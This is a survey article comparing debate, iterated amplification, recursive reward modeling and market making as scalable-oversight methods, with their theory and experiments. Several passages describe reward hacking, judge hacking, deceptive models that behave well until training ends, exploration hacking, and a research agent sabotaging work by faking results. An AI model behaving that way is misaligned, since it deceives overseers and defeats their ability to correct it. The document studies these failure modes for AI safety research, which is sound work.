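# Debate, amplification, reward modeling and market making compared as ways to oversee advanced AI

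## What are the four proposals, and how does each one work?

Debate, iterated amplification, recursive reward modeling and market making are four proposed methods for scalable oversight, which means training AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge without help. OpenAI and DeepMind published the first three in 2018, and market making followed in 2020. In all four, AI systems assist a judge, the person (or weaker AI model) whose verdict supplies the training signal. The proposals differ mainly in how the AI systems help the judge and in what the trained model is rewarded for.

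### The problem they share

Developers often train AI systems on human judgments. People score a system's outputs, or pick the better of two, and training makes the approved behavior more common. Nobody can rate every output, so developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict the ratings and do most of the scoring. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) describes this as separating what to achieve from how to achieve it. The reward model learns the goal from people, and the agent then learns how to achieve it by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error to get a higher score.

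An agent trained this way gets better at whatever scores well, which may drift away from the task. Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting errors in the training signal instead of doing the task well. Leike and colleagues reproduce an example from Atari games, in which researchers froze a finished reward model and trained an agent against it from scratch. The agent's score from the reward model kept rising while its real game score collapsed. Keeping people involved during training helps in a case like this, because they can see that the agent is playing badly and correct the reward model.

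That remedy fails when people cannot see the fault. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples of tasks where one person cannot take in enough to judge an agent's behavior. Waiting for the results could take years. Meanwhile, a model can win approval through the judge's mistakes. This form of reward hacking is called judge hacking, and more ratings from the same judge will only reinforce it.

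Suppose a judge who can add two numbers but no more must check an AI system's answer for the sum of 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2 and 6. The correct answer is 31, but the judge can't tell that 33 is wrong, so training the system on the judge's unaided approval rewards 33 as readily as 31. All four proposals can handle this case, each in its own way.

### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game between two AI debaters:

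1. Both debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They may give the same one.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. The judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who told the most useful truth.
4. One debater's gain is the other's loss, which makes the game zero-sum.

Debate uses self-play for training, as the Go program AlphaGo Zero did. One network can play both sides, and reinforcement learning makes winning moves more likely. A reward model can replace the human judge in most of these games. After training, a user can take the opening answer without running the debate.

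Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," which Irving and colleagues state explicitly and treat as an empirical question. In their example, two debaters answer a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, and Alice replies that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time. Bob points out that expedited service takes two weeks. The exchange stops when one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind. A full comparison of the two places would involve hundreds of considerations, but the judge hears only the line of argument that two strong opponents thought would decide the question.

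In the example with eight numbers, the honest debater disputes the liar's total of 33, so the liar has to say what each half of the list adds up to. The first half really adds up to 9, so the liar claims 9 and 24. The judge can check that these make 33. The honest debater then disputes the 24, and the liar has to split that too, claiming 14 for 5 and 9, and 10 for 2 and 6. The judge adds 2 and 6, gets 8, and the liar loses. The liar could have put the error in another branch, but it has to be somewhere, and the honest debater can find it by disputing the wrong half at each step. The judge has done three additions, and a list of a million numbers would take about twenty. Irving and colleagues use the same halving method on a harder problem, counting the primes below some very large number.

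Debate requires an honest debater who knows which half is wrong. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) note in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the original framework assumed the honest side could simulate AI systems for an exponential number of steps, which limits where the framework applies.

### OpenAI's case for debate and its image test

In OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a public summary of the proposal, Amodei and Irving compared the debaters to expert witnesses before a jury. The jurors know less than either witness but may still be able to tell who has the better argument. Irving later explained the idea's origin in a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019). He had been thinking about models that explain their answers, then about further models to explain the explanations, and the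 series seemed endless. AlphaGo had just shown that machine learning could be very good at zero-sum games, which suggested a solution. If each extra model looks for flaws in the one before, the series becomes a zero-sum game.

Language models in 2018 were too weak for real debates, so OpenAI tested the idea on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a small classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. When those pixels were chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debates, two players saw the whole image and took turns revealing one pixel each. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and the judge picked whichever of the two looked more likely. The honest player won on 88.9% of the images. With four pixels instead of six, the judge was right 48.2% of the time when the pixels were random, and the honest player won 85.2% of the debates.

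The honest player's 88.9% win rate depends on a rule that the liar must name a false digit before play begins. When Irving and colleagues let the liar change its claim during play, and counted any wrong guess by the judge as a win for the liar, the honest player's win rate fell to 74.4%. Most successful lies claimed an 8 or a 9, which were hard to refute because players could reveal only pixels containing ink. The honest player could not, for example, point to blank paper where an 8 would have a stroke.

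This is a narrow test of debate because the players could only reveal real pixels, while debaters using language can make false statements. The players were also search programs that tried out thousands of continuations against the judge before each move, so the test gives evidence about how good play would turn out, but not about whether training would produce it. It does support the modest claim that evidence chosen by opposing players can inform a weak judge better than random evidence, even when a liar chooses half of it. OpenAI called the experiments "quite preliminary" and said that people might be too biased or too limited to judge even the simplest disputed facts, and that debate might need too much computation to compete with less safe methods.

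### Iterated amplification

Amplification drops the contest. Christiano and colleagues have a person work with several copies of the model in training, roughly as a manager works with a staff:

1. The person breaks a question into subquestions, and copies of the current model answer them.
2. The person combines the subanswers into an answer to the original question.
3. The model learns to give that combined answer directly, without the person or the copies. This step is distillation.
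4. The improved model takes over as the assistant, and the process repeats.

In the basic version of amplification, the model learns to reproduce the answer that the team assembled, without anyone scoring its answers. The model's answers are random at first and the person does all the work, so the model starts by learning to answer questions that a person can answer alone. Its answers then help the person with slightly harder questions. To save human time, another model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, and it produces most of the training data.

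In the addition example, the model first learns to add two numbers. A person then splits a list of four numbers into pairs, gives each pair to a copy of the model, and adds the two answers. The model learns to sum all four numbers in one step, and another round teaches it to sum eight. The full tree for eight numbers contains seven additions: four on pairs (giving 4, 5, 14 and 8), two on those results (giving 9 and 22), and one that gives the total, 31. The debate judge needed only three because the debaters skipped every branch they agreed on.

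If distillation were perfect and the rounds never stopped, amplification would produce HCH ("humans consulting HCH"), a person answering questions who can consult copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on. Nobody can build HCH, but it gives amplification a definite target. Christiano and colleagues describe the trained model, if all goes well, as approximating "an exponentially large team" of copies of the person. People disagree about whether such a team would give good answers. They also disagree about factored cognition, the hypothesis that hard questions can be split into small parts, each answerable without seeing the whole.

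According to OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), amplification requires a person who can identify the smaller components of any piece of a task and can do the smallest ones, such as deciding whether one line of a log file looks suspicious. The first requirement is harder to meet. In the podcast interview, Irving imagined well-meaning people using amplification to assess a job applicant without thinking to ask whether the applicant's name was swaying them. In a debate, an opponent who stood to win by asking that question could expose the bias.

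The 2018 amplification experiments covered five artificial tasks. In one, the model had to total a function over every string of zeros and ones that fits a pattern with blanks. The prescribed method was to fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two results. On all five tasks the model learned almost as fast as one trained on correct answers, and it needed tens of thousands of sample decompositions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of labeled examples. But a hand-written program took the person's place, so, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, the experiments don't show whether people can decompose real tasks.

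### Recursive reward modeling

Leike and colleagues keep the ordinary reward-modeling setup and strengthen the person who gives the feedback. They number the agents in a series, A₁, A₂ and so on:

1. The person trains A₁ on a task that they can evaluate alone. Their feedback trains a reward model, and A₁ learns by reinforcement learning to score well on it.
2. A₁'s task is to assist with evaluation, so the person can now use it to grade A₂'s work on something harder.
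3. Those assisted grades train a new reward model, which trains A₂.
4. A₂ helps grade A₃, and the series continues.

One example of recursive reward modeling is training an agent to write a fantasy novel. Reading every draft in full would take far too long, so the person evaluating the drafts relies on helpers that summarize the plot, check the grammar or follow how a character develops. Each of these jobs is simpler than writing the novel, and the person can train each helper with the same method. The helpers have to cover every aspect of the book, because the writing agent may do anything with an aspect that nobody checks.

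For the eight numbers, the person first trains helpers to check the sums of pairs, grading them without assistance. Those helpers let the person grade claims about lists of four. When the top agent claims that the full list adds up to 33, helpers report 9 and 22 for the two halves. The person adds these, gets 31, and gives the claim a poor grade.

Leike and colleagues regard their proposal as a kind of iterated amplification that uses reward modeling instead of imitation. An amplified model copies an answer that a person and some assistants put together, whereas a reward-modeled agent receives only a grade and can earn a good one by any method. It can therefore find solutions that nobody on the grading side would have thought of (AlphaGo's move 37 is the usual example), but it can also find and exploit flaws in the reward model. Leike and colleagues call this reward hacking and say it may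 be the method's greatest weakness. They also leave open whether a helper's small mistakes grow into larger ones later in the series.

### Market making

The fourth proposal, Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020), also uses two models, but only one of them argues. The other forecasts what the judge will end up believing:

1. The forecaster predicts the judge's final answer to a question.
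2. The arguer, seeing that prediction, offers whatever argument would move it most.
3. The forecaster predicts again in light of the argument, and the two repeat this until the forecast settles.
4. The judge reads all the arguments and gives a final answer.

Training penalizes the forecaster for the gap between each of its forecasts and the judge's final answer, and rewards the arguer for how far each argument shifts the forecast. After training, the developers keep the forecaster and discard the arguer.

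Market making takes its name from prediction markets, where people trade shares that pay out a dollar if some event happens, so the price works as a probability. Suppose the price is 50 cents and a trader can do something that raises the true probability to 80%. A hundred dollars buys 200 shares, now worth $160 on average, for an expected profit of $60. Traders can profit from any action that would shift the odds, so a stable price should already reflect every such action. Hubinger replaces the event with the judge's final belief and the trader's actions with arguments. A stable forecast should then match what the judge would think after hearing every argument that could make a difference. He thinks this covers more than debate, where the judge hears only the case for the two most convincing positions.

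For a question with many possible answers, the forecaster gives a probability to each answer the judge might reach. Suppose it first favors 33 as the sum of the eight numbers. The arguer shows that the two halves sum to 9 and 22. The judge can add those, so the forecast moves to 31, and no further argument should change it.

However, this judge needs a reason to believe the 9 and the 22. One commenter on the post objected that a person who can add only two numbers has no reason to trust the arguer's sum for half the list. Hubinger replied that the arguer could cite the forecaster's own answers for the halves. If the forecaster is right about single numbers and about every list shorter than the present one, then the halves are right and the judge need only check the last addition. The commenter agreed that this works for sums, where each step leads to a shorter list, but doubted that questions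 in other subjects can be reduced to simpler ones in this way. Without such a reduction, two false claims can each be used to support the other, as when "8 − 5 = 2" rests on "2 + 5 = 8" and the reverse. Amplification can have the same circularity. In a debate, the opponent can at least point out the circle if it is short enough.

### What all four take for granted

Each of these methods reduces a large question to steps that the judge can handle, but none can correct a judge who gets those steps wrong, for example by believing that 2 + 6 = 10. This hardly matters for arithmetic, but it might for contested subjects, because people tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. Irving and colleagues discuss this tendency, called belief bias, and suggest several remedies, such as majority votes among judges. They leave it to experiments to determine whether people are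 good enough judges.

The proposals also depend on checking, with help, being easier than doing the work. Leike and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and note that it does not hold for questions with very few possible answers. A yes or no given alone is no easier to check than to produce, although an answer given with its reasons usually is. The same is largely true of the total 33 given alone, and in all four methods the judge makes progress only after seeing some of the working. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Irving raised a related worry about debate, which uses a trained model of the judge. If judging well already takes human-level ability, developers would have to align that model before debate could help them align anything. He called the problem unresolved.

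Training also has to find the strategy that the designers intended. This depends on whether the training objective would give the behavior people want if a model fully met it, which researchers call outer alignment, and on whether the trained model actually pursues that objective, which they call inner alignment. In market making, the arguer must optimize only for the next shift in the forecast, because one that planned ahead could get more reward by releasing its information in tiny pieces. Debate could go wrong in training even if honesty is the best way to play. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, lose the skill of exposing lies because they no longer meet any, and are then easily beaten when one of them starts lying again.

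## What does theory promise for each, and on what assumptions?

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) compares amplification, recursive reward modeling, debate and eight other proposals on outer alignment, inner alignment, training cost and capability. The last two matter because a training method that achieves both kinds of alignment can still be too costly or too weak for anyone to use.

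### Hubinger's four criteria

The first two criteria are outer alignment and inner alignment. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the method without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system could do the work people want from advanced AI. Hubinger gave no scores, and in most of his verdicts he named the question on which the answer depends.

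| | Amplification (by imitation) | Recursive reward modeling | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer alignment | Depends on whether HCH is aligned, which depends on the people in it | Very open, because the ideal limit mixes people with reward-seeking models | Open; honest and helpful advice must be the likeliest way to win |
| Inner alignment | Needs a separate check on the model | Needs the same check, which may be harder to apply | Needs debaters that can inspect each other's internals |
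| Training competitiveness | Likely good for reasoning, poor for fine motor control | Needs human feedback but no demonstrations | Self-play did well in Go, but human judges slow it down |
| Performance competitiveness | Depends on whether people can break down every hard task | Can use ideas and long-term strategies that no person would think of | Strong theoretical case |

Amplification has an advantage on outer alignment because its ideal limit, HCH, contains only people. That advantage disappears if the model is rewarded for winning the approval of the person and assistants instead of for copying their answer, because the limit then contains models that may have learned to game the approval. Hubinger has the same worry about recursive reward modeling. He also notes that in debate, a complex argument may be harder to defend than a simple one, whether or not it is true.

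All three proposals need a separate remedy for inner alignment because they only specify what earns a reward. A model with other goals could earn the same reward by behaving well until training ends. For amplification and recursive reward modeling, Hubinger adds a second training signal. The person, helped by the current model, estimates how likely the model is to do something catastrophic, and the model is trained to lower that estimate. Making the estimate requires transparency tools, which reveal what a model is computing internally.

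Hubinger suggests checking models for myopia because detecting deception directly may be too hard. A myopic model chooses each output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to HCH's answer, and ignores the consequences. Deceiving anyone now for a later gain would not help it meet that standard. Recursive reward modeling may not allow this check at every step, because its rewards can depend on a long series of actions.

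In Hubinger's version of debate, the debaters inspect each other with transparency tools and show the judge any evidence of deception. But one debater has to argue for a position it doesn't believe, so the rules can't simply forbid deception. Teaching debaters to catch deceptive models also seems to require some deceptive models to practice on.

The list of 11 proposals doesn't include market making, which came later. In the comments on his post about it, Hubinger said its main attraction was that it gets results similar to debate's through a mechanism that suits myopic models. He still thought that without a further remedy, most training setups of this kind would probably produce a deceptive model, or at least not the intended one.

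### What a limited judge can decide with help

The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve or check them. The argument models the judge as a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

With a proof from a single untrusted adviser, this judge can decide any problem in NP, the class of problems where every "yes" answer has a proof that is quick to check. A filled-in sudoku is such a proof, since it is easy to check even though the solution may be hard to find.

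PSPACE is a larger class that contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. A full proof would have to answer every possible reply, which is far too much to read. But if two perfect players play the game, the judge can see who wins. Irving and colleagues proved in 2018 that debate between perfect players lets a polynomial-time judge decide every problem in PSPACE.

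*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that the proof can use the same halving method as the eight-number sum. Halving a computation of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps a thousand times leaves one step, which the judge checks.

Hubinger ranks the proposals by the complexity classes they reach. He puts recursive reward modeling and approval-based amplification at NP. Debate reaches NEXP, where proofs may be exponentially long, if the debaters can cross-examine each other. In cross-examination, a debater questions an earlier copy of its opponent, which makes it harder for the opponent to change its story as the debate goes on.

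The complexity class that market making reaches is disputed. A commenter on Hubinger's post put it at NP, because the judge has to reach the right answer using only arguments that fit in a readable transcript, whereas a debate judge only has to say which of two arguments is better. Hubinger argues that if the arguer can cite the forecaster's own answers, as in the eight-number sum, market making reaches further than debate, to R, the class of all problems that a computer can solve given unlimited time and memory.

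This result depends on demanding assumptions about the judge. The commenter objected that people would have to trust the forecaster's answers to questions they couldn't check. Early in training, many of those answers would be worthless, but the judge's feedback would treat them as correct. Hubinger's proof for sums also assumes that the judge accepts only two forms of argument. He thought that a judge could in theory find suitable rules for any solvable problem, but the commenter doubted that real people could.

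The commenter also questioned whether training would settle on the truth. Once the forecaster is always right, the arguer gets no reward, so it might do better by choosing arguments at random to keep the forecaster from predicting correctly. Hubinger answered that an arguer that considers its effect on the forecaster isn't myopic in the sense he requires. Market making's top ranking therefore depends on the judge being unusually disciplined and the arguer being myopic in this sense.

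All of these rankings assume perfect players. Hubinger says that no trained model will be arbitrarily strong, so the practical difference between NP and NEXP "might be very minimal." The rankings also don't show that a partly trained model gets more reward as it becomes more accurate. If an answer depends on 100 smaller answers, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 37%. Training might then penalize a correct answer because of a mistake in another one.

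### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In the eight-number example, the honest debater always knew which half of the list had the wrong total. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described obfuscated arguments, where the honest debater lacks that kind of knowledge. Such an argument contains a flaw that neither debater can feasibly find.

Suppose a dishonest debater claims that 8,633 is prime. If it weren't, it would have a factor between 2 and 92, so the debater splits that range into three parts and claims that each part contains no factor. The honest debater can find the factor 89 and challenge the claim about the third part. But if the number is instead the product of two random 500-digit primes, a quick calculation called the Miller–Rabin test shows that it isn't prime without revealing its factors, and no known method would find them in a reasonable time. Both debaters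 then know that at least one of the three claims is false, but they don't know which.

The honest debater can only guess where to look. If each claim splits into ten smaller ones and the debate lasts five rounds, a debater choosing at random finds the flaw once in 100,000 debates. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) points out that amplification has this problem too. Each assistant could search its own range and report finding no factor, and the person would combine the reports into a wrong answer.

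Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2023, avoids the problem by dropping the step-by-step splitting. A debater has to write out the whole argument in a form that people could check, and an honest debater can then win without enormous computing power. However, the argument becomes very long. A debater defending a large piece of software would have to document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

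### Prover-estimator debate

The 2025 protocol keeps the splitting but gives the two debaters different jobs. The prover, Alice, makes the argument. The estimator, Bob, only has to say how likely each part is to be true:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the claim is true.
2. Alice splits the claim into subclaims, and Bob gives probabilities for those.
3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
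4. They split that subclaim in the same way, and continue until the remaining claim is simple enough for a person to judge.

In each round, Alice earns a reward if she correctly predicts the direction of Bob's error and loses reward if she is wrong. Before the last round, her prediction is tested by whether Bob's new probabilities fit his previous one, and in the last round human judgment decides whether she was right.

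Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Suppose Alice claims that a huge composite number is prime and offers ten ranges, one of which contains a factor. Bob gives the main claim a probability near zero and gives each range a 90% chance of being free of factors. If Alice bets that 90% is too low for some range, and a judge can settle the matter, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so her average gain is zero. Betting that 90% is too high does no better.

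Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice in this game can earn a guaranteed minimum average reward against any Bob, provided that she knows the answers to her subclaims and her argument is stable. They also prove that for any dishonest Alice, some Bob can hold her average reward down while using only moderately more computation than she does. The extra computation is moderate only when each claim has few subclaims, because the bound on Bob's work grows as 8 to the power of the number of subclaims, a factor of about a billion for ten subclaims.

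Stability means that small doubts about the parts of an argument add up to only a small doubt about the whole. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. Suppose two thirds of the published studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that a majority do. Overturning the claim takes errors in at least a quarter of the favorable studies, so ρ is 4. For a conclusion that needs all ten of its subclaims to be true, ρ is 10. If exactly one of the ten is false, and each is equally likely to be that one, then each has only a 10% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion is certain to be wrong.

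The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ raised to the number of rounds. With five rounds, the drug argument needs about 1,000 debates and the argument that depends on all ten parts needs about 100,000, which is no better than guessing.

An unstable argument loses even when it is correct. The protocol would reject the ten-range argument for a number that really is prime, because it can't distinguish that argument from the same one about a composite number, so Alice would need to find another. The protocol is therefore useful only where stable arguments exist, but a dishonest Alice gains nothing by making an unstable one. Many mathematical proofs depend on every step, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematical subclaims to proof-checking software and using debate for matters like scientific evidence. The original main theorem defined stability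 incorrectly, and a July 2026 revision fixed the error.

The theorems assume players who find their best strategies. Guan and Hou tried to train such players in *When Debate Fails* (2026). Their prover and estimator both started from a 1-billion-parameter language model and debated answers to multiple-choice questions about long passages. Larger commercial models judged the final claims. The prover was trained by reinforcement learning, and the estimator was trained to match the judges' verdicts.

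Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, the subclaims drifted from the claim they were supposed to support, and nearly all of the estimator's probabilities were close to 50%.

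Guan and Hou conclude that the assumptions behind prover-estimator debate break down in training, and that the cause is structural rather than a matter of scale. Their experiment is too limited to establish this, because the prover barely changed from its starting point, the debates were shallow, and they didn't measure obfuscation. They also say that the results don't refute the protocol. The experiment does show that a good incentive doesn't help a model that can't yet write coherent subclaims.

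### How much of a debate the judge has to read

Human time is expensive, so it also matters how much of a debate the judge has to read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues found in 2026 that a judge needs to inspect on the order of log n bits of a debate to reach the right verdict on a question n bits long. This holds for essentially every problem that debate can decide efficiently.

The method adds one step to the end of an ordinary debate. Checking the transcript is a computation made up of m simple logical operations, and Alice writes out the result of each one. Bob either accepts the final result or points to one operation that he says is wrong. The judge reads the location Bob gave, which takes about log₂ m bits, and then three more bits, which are Alice's result for that operation and its two inputs. If the result doesn't follow from the inputs, Alice loses.

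For a computation of a million operations, the judge reads about 23 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that for a question of a million bits, the judge needs to read only around 20 bits, however complex the problem. That figure is a little low, because the count depends on how much work it takes to check the debate. If the number of operations is the square of the question's length, the judge needs about 43 bits for the same question, which is still very few.

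The saving applies only to the judge. Alice may have to write an enormous transcript, and the proof allows both debaters unlimited computing power. The proof also measures the saving in bits, whereas a person may need a lot of background to understand even one step of a real argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with limited computing power and debates between actual language models as open problems.

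### The UK AI Security Institute's case for debate

Much of this theory comes from people who worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), written by four of the institute's researchers, outlines how debate might support a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The paper formed the basis of the alignment section of the institute's May 2025 research agenda.

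Debate appeals to Buhl and colleagues because it could put an upper limit on how often a system gives wrong answers, even when people can't check those answers directly. It would also let researchers replace the vague question of whether a model is scheming with the question of whether it has missed any large reward available in the debate game. Buhl and colleagues expect this research to be valuable even if AI systems do most alignment work, because people will still have to evaluate what those systems propose.

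Institute researchers were still working on debate in 2026, when two of them, including Irving, co-wrote the paper on how much a judge must read. Irving announced in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving to start a nonprofit for alignment research. He is now chief scientist of the nonprofit, Resolution, according to 80,000 Hours.

The safety case concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. The agent works in an offline data center for perhaps 12 hours and produces a paper. A version of the agent trained to check papers then debates this one several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time. They then reset the data center. The argument that this is safe has four main premises:

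1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play. This requires a proof that debaters with realistic computing power can play that well, signs that training has stopped improving them, and evidence that it hasn't settled on some worse strategy.
2. Debaters who play that well are rarely wrong. Debate must give nearly the same answers as an exhaustive version that follows every branch, so obfuscated arguments must not win. The exhaustive version must itself find the truth, and small errors must not change its result. Human judges must not be wrong in systematic ways, and the model that stands in for them must copy them accurately.
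3. The error rate stays low after deployment. The developers ensure this by continuing to train the agent through debates about its current work.
4. The remaining errors can't add up to serious harm. Sabotage must take more bad actions than the agent can get away with in one run, and separate runs must not be able to coordinate.

Buhl and colleagues say the argument isn't strong with current techniques. One major gap is in the first premise, because a model might deliberately avoid trying certain strategies so that training never reinforces them. They call this exploration hacking and have only early ideas for ruling it out. It is a version of the inner alignment problem. Hubinger wanted transparency tools for that problem in 2020, and Buhl and colleagues also expect to need new methods for looking inside models.

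The second premise also has gaps. Buhl and colleagues offer no evidence yet for stability, and they expect good human judgment to be one of the hardest things to secure. Some truths may be difficult to argue for step by step, such as an experienced researcher's sense of which project is promising. A debater could also defend a falsehood by using one word in two senses in different subclaims, which cross-examination would catch but prover-estimator debate doesn't.

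The last two premises hold only where a few mistakes can't do great harm. Buhl and colleagues think this could be true of an early research agent under careful controls, but probably not of the most dangerous superhuman systems. A single bad action by one of those systems could do great harm before retraining.

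## How have amplification, reward modeling and market making held up?

Researchers have tested these three proposals less than debate, and have mostly tested parts of each one. The most important part of amplification is factored cognition, the hypothesis that people can split hard questions into small pieces. If the hypothesis is false, neither HCH nor a model that imitates it perfectly can answer hard questions well.

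### What factored cognition claims

Ought, a nonprofit that ran experiments on the hypothesis from 2018 to 2020, explained it in *Factored Cognition* with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes for a task and 100 assistants who are as capable and motivated as you are. Each assistant also has 15 minutes, but you see their answers instantly. They each have 100 assistants of their own, and so on. Ought wanted to know which tasks you still couldn't do, however many levels of assistants were added.

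The subtasks have to be self-contained, so that someone can solve them without knowing what they are for. A person working on one piece of a physics problem need not know that it concerns physics, whereas members of an ordinary team usually know the team's goal. A more formal version of the idea defines an explanation of a statement *s* as a list of statements *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, together with the claim that they jointly imply *s*. Each statement on the list can be explained in the same way, until only statements that a person can check are left.

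### Ought's experiments with people

In late 2018, 103 volunteer programmers tried to solve mathematical puzzles from the website Project Euler in relay. Each worked for ten minutes, then passed the notes and code to someone new. Goldhaber and Evans, in *Solving math problems by relay*, estimate that one player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. The volunteers started 40 puzzles and solved four. They spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle, though the time was unevenly spread and only 25 puzzles had more than five players.

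One puzzle passed through 41 players, and none fixed a one-line bug that probably kept them from solving it. A participant recalled opening ten-page documents that had no clear next step and sometimes took the full ten minutes to read. Players made progress more easily when an earlier player had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

The relay was a loose test of factored cognition because players could see the whole puzzle. It also had no proper comparison with solo work. Goldhaber, who led the project, later said there wasn't much to conclude about the larger question. The puzzles, the teams or the software could have been to blame.

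In March 2019 Ought switched from asking participants to split up tasks to asking them to split up the evaluation of answers. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons. Checking an answer is often easier than producing it, and splitting up any interesting task had required extremely large trees of subtasks. Evaluation also suits machine learning better, because when a model can't copy a demonstration exactly, the demonstration alone isn't enough to determine which of the model's imperfect attempts is best.

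In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a music critic thought of an album but could read no more than 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review. One answered honestly and the other tried to convince the judge of a wrong answer, though neither could misquote the text. The judge could ask up to six questions. Each question produced two rival answers, and a different judge chose between them in the same way.

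These trees also grew too large. In an extreme case, 22 participants worked on 195 assignments over more than two months without reaching an answer. Ought then let the two experts agree on a single branch to explore, much as debaters do. By October 2019, Ought had not shown that the method worked reliably. It had also tried using GPT-2, a language model from that year, to split factual questions automatically, and got about 30% of the final answers right, but this is weak evidence about what current models could do.

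Ought (2020) then tried a simpler design with much smaller trees. An expert read a film review, made a true or false claim about it, and supported the claim with subclaims and quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. Every participant saw one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. If the pooled estimate for any step fell below a cutoff, the whole claim counted as false.

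| What participants evaluated | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| The claim split into subclaims with quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

These figures overstate the method's accuracy because Ought chose each row's cutoff after seeing the data. Rejecting every claim would have scored 51%. With two other settings, accuracy for the full trees was 59% and 55%. The results also don't establish whether the third row is really better than the second. That comparison bears most directly on factored cognition because only the third row involves splitting the argument.

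The mistakes are more informative. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "kids" and "brats," but the critic meant immature adults. This was clear from the whole review, but the evidence was scattered and no short quotation could correct the impression. In one setting, participants accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases they did not notice that some key evidence was missing, which is hard for a judge who sees only one step to detect.

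Ought expected larger trees and better instructions to help. Years later Wei Dai, a frequent critic of amplification, commented on *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020) that the results seemed inconclusive and that he could find no later ones. Ought kept the idea but changed the emphasis. A later Ought primer, also called *Factored Cognition*, presents it as a way to build systems whose reasoning steps people can supervise directly, rather than systems trained only on final results.

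### Do aligned parts make an aligned whole?

A vast team of people with little context might not be safe, even if it could solve hard problems. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute pressed this point against Christiano in 2018. If good people operated a giant computer by hand, each following simple rules, the program might still do something terrible. Their goodness wouldn't stop it, because none of them would understand what the program was doing.

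Yudkowsky's test case was a team whose members each work for one day. They start out knowing only arithmetic but can learn algebra that day. He asked how such a team could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that relies on calculus. He could see it happening only if the members were blindly carrying out the steps of some larger intelligence, in which case their good intentions would not influence the result.

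Christiano replied that he had never argued that aligned parts guarantee an aligned whole. He thinks misalignment comes from particular kinds of optimization, such as searching for whatever will win approval. His plan was to start with weak agents that don't do this, combine them in a way that adds capability but not harmful optimization, and repeat. He agreed that amplification fails if combining agents can't avoid adding harmful optimization. He thought the dispute was about how far thinking can be decomposed, and hoped to settle it by finding simple tasks on which the two of them expected different results.

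They also disagreed about imitation. Yudkowsky liked the fact that an exact copy of a person has the person's values and no hidden extras. Ordinary training can't guarantee this. A program trained to solve a Rubik's cube might also send out phone signals, and testing whether it solves the cube won't reveal them. But he thought an AI system able to copy people exactly would already be dangerously powerful, and a rougher copy would lose the guarantee. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said he was relying instead on an overseer that can see why a weaker model acts as it does, and on techniques for preventing rare but disastrous failures. He called both of these hard problems.

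Christiano also invited other people to find faults in amplification. *Prize for probable problems* reports that Wei Dai won $5,000 for arguments about how hard it is to learn corrigibility in small pieces. Corrigibility is the disposition to accept correction and stay under human control. This difficulty is serious for amplification because the method relies on giving each worker only a small piece of a task.

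### The comparison with real organizations

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, criticized the claim that HCH would be capable in a 2022 post he labeled an uncharitable rant. He called HCH an infinite bureaucracy. Companies already try to divide mental work among people who each understand part of it, and he thought anyone who had worked in one would know how badly this goes. For example, a lawyer and a business owner usually write a worse contract together than a business owner who knows the law would write alone.

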